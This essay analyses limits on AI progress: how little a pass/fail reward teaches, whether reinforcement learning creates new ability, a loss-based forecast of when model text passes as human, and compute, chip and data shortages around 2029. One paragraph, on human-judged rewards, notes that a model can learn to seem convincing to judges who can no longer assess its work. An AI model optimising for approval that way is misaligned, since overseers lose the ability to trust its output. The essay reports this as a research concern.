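If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets an A_i of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every A_i is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

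A model can learn from its own attempts, scored by tests that don't depend on what anyone has written. Suppose a model tries a strange way of sorting a list, and a timer shows that it runs twice as fast as the standard method. Training will favour it, even if every programmer on the web would have called it a mistake. Measurements on real equipment can also supply new facts, which a proof checker cannot. Silver and Sutton's proposal that models learn from experience relies on the same principle.

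### How much a reward can teach

A single verdict at the end of a long attempt carries very little information. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated how little in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). At the start of pretraining, a model can learn at most about 16 bits from each token, because that is the information needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of 100,000. Later, when the model can predict most of the text, each token provides only about 3 bits.

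In reinforcement learning, an attempt that either passes or fails offers at most 1 bit. The first version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, used about 12,000 tokens for each problem from AIME, a US mathematics competition, and a later version used 23,000. At more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model gets

1 bit ÷ 10,000 tokens = 0.0001 bits per token

at most, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that an attempt takes about a million tokens, which makes the gap about a hundred times wider.

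In *bits per sample*, Patel points out that a verdict on an attempt carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the average verdict carries 0.08 bits, and if it succeeds once in a thousand, 0.01 bits. A model that almost never succeeds therefore learns very little from each attempt, which is why this training works only after pretraining has made the model fairly good.

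The comparison also overstates pretraining's advantage. Much of a well-trained model's loss comes from details that can't be predicted, such as a stranger's favourite colour, and learning them doesn't help it predict other text. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a loss of 2.8 bits per token, close to Ord's figure of 3, but 2.6 of those bits are irreducible. If we count only the remaining 0.2, the gap for attempts of 10,000 tokens falls from about 30,000 times to about 2,000.

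The content of the bits matters more than their number. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, observes that reinforcement learning often produces large gains within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within ten. It argues that this happens because every bit of reward concerns success at the task, while most bits in pretraining concern wording irrelevant to it. The essay also notes that training a model to predict its own successful attempts word by word supplies far more bits but works less well. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) similarly argues that only the features of an attempt that affect success correlate with the reward, so training can separate them from the rest.

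Experiments by the company Thinking Machines, reported in *LoRA Without Regret*, support both the estimate and the reply. The researchers trained only a small set of parameters added to a finished model. For reinforcement learning, this worked as well as training the whole model, which they had expected because rewards carry little information. A million attempts supply at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. That is far too little to learn English from, but it can apparently be enough to change how a model uses what it already knows.

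Ord accepts that some bits are worth much more than others and that his figures are upper limits. He expects the shortage to reduce breadth more than depth. Pretraining on human text should slow down near the top of the human range, where there are no better techniques left to copy. The systems that learned Go and Atari games by reinforcement passed human level without slowing, but they mastered one game at a time, and learning one usually made it harder to learn another.

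### Whether this training creates ability

Reinforcement learning needs a good starting model, so rewards may only bring out abilities that the model gained in pretraining. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. They gave each model many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

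The trained models did better than the original models on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt score from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

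Training can raise a model's single-attempt score while lowering its pass@256, the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts. A model that solves each problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving any given one within 256 attempts (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶). If training raises that success rate to 60% on some problems and lowers it to zero on others, the single-attempt score rises sharply and pass@256 falls.

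Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved on a school-level test, and found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of the problems. They concluded that the original model still limits what the trained models can do. Training on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, did extend what a model could solve. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov argues that if rewards mostly bring out existing ability, the pretrained model limits what they can achieve, so running out of text would limit reasoning models as well.

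Later papers disagree. Cai and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which longer, carefully controlled training did extend what models could solve. Their own method finds problems that a model can't solve, or can barely solve, in 256 attempts, and trains it on a teacher's worked solutions to a few of them before reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. But the teacher supplied the missing ideas, so the result fits Yue and colleagues' finding about stronger models and doesn't show that rewards alone would have been enough.

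*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) is a more direct challenge. It attributes the fall in pass@256 to continued training on problems that the model can already solve, which makes its attempts less varied. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests. The model also became able to solve some problems that it could not solve before, without a teacher.

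Studies of what changes inside the models don't settle the matter:

| Paper | Finding | Points towards |
|---|---|---|
| *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) | 13 internal features linked to reasoning were inactive early in training and active by the end | New ability |
| *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) | Training changed the model's outputs but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally | Existing ability |
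| *LUMOS* (2026) | The advantage over training on worked examples was large at 7 billion parameters and much smaller at 32 billion | New ability in small models, existing ability in large ones |

For long tasks, the distinction between learning new abilities and becoming more reliable at existing ones matters less. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in 10³⁰ attempts, which is effectively never. If training raises the success rate of each step to 99%, the model completes the proof 37% of the time. The model could already do each step before training, but no feasible number of attempts would have produced the whole proof. Yue and colleagues limited attempts to about 16,000 tokens in most of their tests and used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so their results provide little evidence about work of this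 length.

### Answers that nobody had written down

AI has gone beyond what people had found in some areas where a program can check the results. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to propose changes to computer programs and automatic tests to select which versions to keep. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square grids of numbers) with complex entries using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969.

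The method AlphaEvolve found was new, so its language models could not have copied it or reached it by choosing the answer most authors gave. They may have combined known techniques, but testing identified a combination that worked. AlphaEvolve did not retrain the models during its search, so this result doesn't show that rewards create new ability in a model.

Patel gives AlphaGo as an example of training that did create a new strategy. In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program's 37th move surprised expert commentators. AlphaGo had practised against versions of itself. Such games are evenly matched, which makes them the most informative kind, because each side wins about half of them. Neither this result nor the arithmetic one required new facts about the world, because the rules of Go and arithmetic already determine what works.

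Games and mathematics are also unusually easy to check. A program that checks formal proofs can point to a faulty line, so a failed proof can give a model much more feedback than pass or fail. Most work has no such test, and skill at work that has one doesn't reliably carry over to the rest. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) found that a model can learn the intended strategy for the tasks it practises and then fall back on a worse one for unfamiliar tasks. Patel observes that models among the best in the world at programming contests still leave obvious bugs in large projects. He suspects that rewards favour matching each problem to a familiar recipe, because a model rarely happens to try the more general approach of thinking about what the project as a whole needs.

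When no program can check a model's work, developers can use people's judgements as the reward. This lets the model somewhat exceed the skill of its judges, because people can often recognise a better essay or design than they could produce. But the model learns to produce what people approve of, so once its work is too complicated for them to judge, a higher score may mean only that it has become more convincing.

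## What a limit on text means for when AI exceeds people

One forecast of when AI will match human experts is also based on whether people can tell a model's work from a person's. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, asked how much compute it would take to train a model whose long texts nobody could distinguish from human ones. Their method became known as the Direct Approach.

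The method assumes that a model must be competent if nobody can distinguish its work from an expert's. For example, a model that writes research papers like a scientist's should be able to do the reasoning those papers require. The reverse isn't true, since a program can play Go brilliantly without playing like a person. AI might therefore automate a job long before it could pass for the people who do it, so the method gives only an upper bound on the compute needed to automate the job.

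### Loss as evidence for a judge

A model's loss is the entropy of the text plus a second quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

D(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q) over human text, where p is the true probability of each token and q is the model's. An ideal judge who knows both sets of probabilities could use them to judge whether a person or the model wrote a text. If people would write "however" at a given point in a text 10% of the time and the model would 8% of the time, seeing it there multiplies the odds of a human author by 1.25, which is 0.22 nats of evidence. On human text, the judge gains an average of D(p‖q) nats of evidence per token. In the Chinchilla scaling law, D(p‖q) is L − E, the loss above the irreducible part.

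Strictly, that is the rate at which the judge recognises human text as human. The rate for text the model wrote is D(q‖p), which the loss doesn't measure. The two rates are nearly equal when the model is close to human text everywhere, but a model could be convincing almost everywhere and occasionally write something recognisably not human. Sempere (2023) raised this possibility in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, comparing it to the badly drawn hands in some AI images.

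People need more text than an ideal judge would to work out who wrote it. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that people learn from each token at a constant fraction of the ideal rate, and call the ratio between the two rates the slowdown factor. They proposed to measure it by showing volunteers a text one word at a time until the volunteers were 90% sure who wrote it. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which uses the method to forecast dates, instead took a median of 53 from a poll of Epoch AI's staff. Sempere objected that people who knew they were slow could correct for it, and thought it more likely that people sometimes count evidence for the right answer as evidence against it.

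In a recent informal test for *Can AI Replace Me Already?*, the writer Hanania asked readers which of three op-eds was written by a human. Claude and ChatGPT wrote the other two. On one topic, 67% of 613 readers chose correctly, and on another, 47% of 592 did. Guessing would give 33%. This fits the idea that human judges are slow to distinguish model text from human text, but the test can't give a value for the slowdown factor because finished chatbots imitating one writer are too different from a pretrained model.

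### How much compute a convincing paper would take

Suppose the target is a scientific paper of 5,600 tokens, the average length Epoch AI used. If human judges are 53 times slower than an ideal judge, the model must be good enough that an ideal judge would need about 105 tokens to tell its text from a human's.

Barnett and Besiroglu let the judge start undecided and stop at 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1, which takes 2.2 nats. The judge stops on the wrong side one time in ten, so the average net evidence is 0.8 × 2.2, or 1.76 nats. The model's loss above the floor can therefore be at most

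1.76 ÷ 105 ≈ 0.017 nats per token

The scaling law then gives the cheapest model that reaches this loss:

| Constants | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rounded | 83 trillion | 41,000 trillion | 2 × 10³¹ |
| Refitted | 46 trillion | 610 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁹ |

The model would need about 100 times the effective stock of 400 trillion tokens with the original constants, but only 1.5 times with the refitted ones.

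The results depend just as strongly on the length of the text. Making it ten times as long multiplies the compute by about three million with the original constants and by 400,000 with the refitted ones. Dividing the slowdown factor by ten has the same effect.

### What a fixed stock of text does to the estimate

Now suppose that developers have only 400 trillion tokens but can make the model as large as they like. The term for model size disappears, and with the original rounded constants the loss above the floor is

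B/D^β = 411 / (4 × 10¹⁴)^0.28 ≈ 0.034 nats per token

No amount of extra compute would lower it within the formula. Odds of 100 to 1 take 4.6 nats, so an ideal judge would reach them after about 140 tokens, roughly a paragraph. The refitted constants leave 0.0095 nats and give about 480 tokens. The table also shows the 90% threshold and two other sets of constants:

| Constants | Loss above the floor (nats) | Ideal judge, 100 to 1 | Ideal judge, 90% sure | Judge 53 times slower, 90% sure |
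|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rounded | 0.034 | 140 tokens | 52 tokens | 2,800 tokens |
| Original, unrounded | 0.028 | 160 tokens | 62 tokens | 3,300 tokens |
| Refitted | 0.0095 | 480 tokens | 185 tokens | 9,800 tokens |
| Refitted, outliers included | 0.003 | 1,400 tokens | 520 tokens | 28,000 tokens |

The fit in the last row includes five training runs that Besiroglu and colleagues left out of theirs. At the 90% threshold, a 5,600-token paper would be too long to pass with either version of the original constants but would pass with either version of the refit. With a slowdown factor of 10 instead of 53, the paper would fail in every row, but only narrowly in the last, where the judge would need about 5,200 tokens.

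The entropy of text matters even more than these constants. The judge compares the model with real text, so if the true entropy is lower than the fitted E, the judge has more evidence than the formula implies. The standard error on the refitted E is 0.03 nats, three times the loss that the fixed stock leaves above the floor. If the true entropy were 0.03 nats lower, the ideal judge would reach 100 to 1 in about 120 tokens instead of 480.

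The calculation also extends the scaling law to 800 times as much text as its largest experiment used. It shows how a shortage of text could keep a model that only imitates people from passing as human over very long texts, but it can't show whether 400 trillion tokens is too little.

Average loss may be the wrong quantity to use. A reader of Barnett's post *A proposed method for forecasting TAI* pointed out that developers have probably already trained on all the scientific papers they can get. More text about other subjects could keep lowering the average loss without making a model better at science.

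### The original forecasts and how they have fared

In another copy of the post, *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett estimated that transformative AI would need 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP of compute with 2022 algorithms, with an upper limit of 10⁴⁰. Transformative AI means AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He reached these figures partly by judging how long a text Chinchilla could keep coherent, using that to estimate a slowdown factor, and extrapolating to the length of a scientific paper. He thought the method would most likely be useless for forecasting, but hoped it would be better than comparisons with the human brain.

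Epoch AI's interactive version added projections of spending, chip performance and algorithmic progress. Its published settings give a 57% chance of enough compute for transformative AI by 2030. The median year is 2029 and the 90th percentile is 2084. The amount of text is not an input, so the forecast relies on the assumption that a developer with enough compute will also have enough data.

Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* tested how much its forecast depends on its assumptions. The baseline median, from a 2024 run, was 2033. Requiring ten times as much convincing text moved the median to 2057, and assuming that human judges are only two to five times slower than ideal moved it to 2076. In a separate version of the calculation, replacing the original Chinchilla constants with the refitted ones moved the median from 2054 to 2044. Convergence Analysis listed a shortage of data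 among the open questions.

The median date of 2029 has not arrived, but we can compare today's compute with Barnett's range. Nesov estimates that the largest training run of 2026 uses 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If better methods have cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year since 2022, that run is equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2022 terms, just below the range. If they have cut it tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the run is equivalent to about 10³¹ FLOP, which is within the range.

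The bound now looks loose for some kinds of work. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, the proof was 17.4 million lines long before Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Nobody would mistake the original for a person's work, so AI exceeded people here without first learning to write proofs the way a person would.

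This happened partly because developers stopped relying on imitation. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning and better data can improve a model's work much more than they improve its loss. A forecast based on loss misses these gains, and a shortage of text doesn't necessarily prevent them.

### Text, money and chips around 2029

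In his 2025 essay *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov argues that text will run short at about the time developers can no longer keep increasing their spending. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. The largest system planned for 2026 would have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips, giving it about 160 times as much computing power in total. That is growth of 3.55 times a year.

Most of that growth came from spending. At the same pace, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thinks companies could just about afford the first, but not the second unless AI has become far more useful by then. Once spending levels off, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4 times a year. Repeating the roughly 2,000-fold growth from 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years, until 2050. Nesov later revised that date to about 2045, to allow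 for spending that still grows by 10% a year.

A shortage of text makes the slowdown worse. In this essay, Nesov estimates that a developer with 100 trillion tokens of good text would have to train on them 14 times for a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Compute added after that would bring smaller gains than the same increase did in the 2020s, when new text was still available.

Chip supply points to a similar date. Redwood Research estimated in 2025 that AI chips used about 15% of chip factories' capacity, so their production could double fewer than three times before someone had to build more factories. It expected growth in compute to slow by around 2029 and AI progress to slow perhaps two or three years later.

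*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how slower compute growth would affect AI's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If compute growth fell from 3.55 to 1.4 times a year, as Nesov describes, both would grow almost four times more slowly. A time horizon that had been doubling every six months would then double about every 23 months.

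The long slowdown in Nesov's essay happens only if AI fails to reach the abilities that would justify much more spending, and if reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. By late 2026, many forecasters expected AI to reach the abilities that would justify that spending before the money ran short. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised if full automation were not close by the end of 2028, unless people deliberately slow AI development. On that timetable, AI would be doing the research before or just as text runs out, and the shortage would matter mainly for what happens afterwards.

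### How timeline models treat data

Most models that forecast when AI will exceed people have no separate parameter for data. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) extends the trend in time horizons and adds the effect of AI speeding up its own development. It assumes data improves in proportion to algorithms. The group also describes two earlier models, Tom Davidson's and Epoch AI's GATE, which multiply training compute by software efficiency and compare the result with an estimate of what human-level AI needs.

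With Eli Lifland's settings, the AI Futures Project member's median forecast from the model was late 2030. He moved it by hand to mid-2032, mainly because of possible mistakes in the model and data shortages that it leaves out. He guessed that modelling data would lengthen the forecast "a bit", at least where developers cannot fully rely on synthetic data.

Whether data can be treated as part of algorithmic progress depends on where it comes from. Redwood Research points out that a better program for filtering web pages is much like a better algorithm, because someone writes it once and can apply it to any amount of text. Examples bought from experts instead accumulate with spending, as chips do, and a developer with twice the compute doesn't automatically get more from them. A model based on proportional progress is therefore least reliable for skills that developers have to teach with hand-made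 data.

One exception is *Long-form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years*, which simulates the delay from a shortage of data for training a model to work on one project for months. It argues that the AI 2027 scenario, which the same forecasting group published in 2025, overlooks this shortage, and that the shortage could delay advanced AI by years or even decades. More ordinary web text would hardly help, since most pages record no long project.

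Recent updates have moved forecasts earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an AI that companies would rather keep than all their human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the forecasts slightly again and drew on new evidence about revenue and how much AI speeds up work. Trends in these measures already reflect any slowdown that data shortages have caused so far, but they don't indicate whether a shortage will start in 2028.

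### What the three views imply for 2027 to 2031

None of the three views comes with a year-by-year forecast, but each has implications for this period:

| View | Implication for 2027 to 2031 | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Usable text runs out | By about 2028 the largest runs depend on repeated or synthetic text, and extra compute brings smaller gains | Pretraining improves as fast as before for years after new text runs short |
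| A shortage slows progress without stopping it | AI research takes longer to automate, but gains then come faster and faster | After automation, each gain takes longer than the last |
| The learning method is the limit | Models improve where developers supply examples and practice, and remain slow to learn unfamiliar jobs | Unfamiliar jobs take much less expert data as ordinary models grow |

More than one of these could be right. Text could run short in 2028 while automated researchers find a more efficient way to learn, and Patel and Forethought would both count that as evidence for their views. Transformer concludes that the people arguing over data disagree mostly about timing. One side expects AI to start transforming the world within months of automating its own research, and the other expects it to take five years, twenty years or longer.

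A slowdown around 2029 would be hard to interpret, because money, chips and text could all run short at once. Comparing progress across different skills would help identify the cause. A shortage of compute should slow progress almost everywhere, while a shortage of human text should slow it more in broad knowledge than in mathematics and programming, where models can generate problems and check the answers. If the learning method is the limit, differences between fields should instead follow the supply of practice tasks, and models should improve in a field soon after developers build good tasks for it.

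Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for leading AI developers, told Transformer that creating those tasks depends heavily on scarce human experts, and that rushing the work would "just produce slop". This is what Patel's view predicts for 2026.

Loss could be used to test the first view. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its pretraining had improved over time and called on other developers to do the same. Perplexity is e raised to the loss in nats, so a loss of 2 is a perplexity of about 7.4. If developers measured it on the same newly written human text each year and also published how much unique text they had trained on, outsiders could see whether the improvement levels off when new text runs out.
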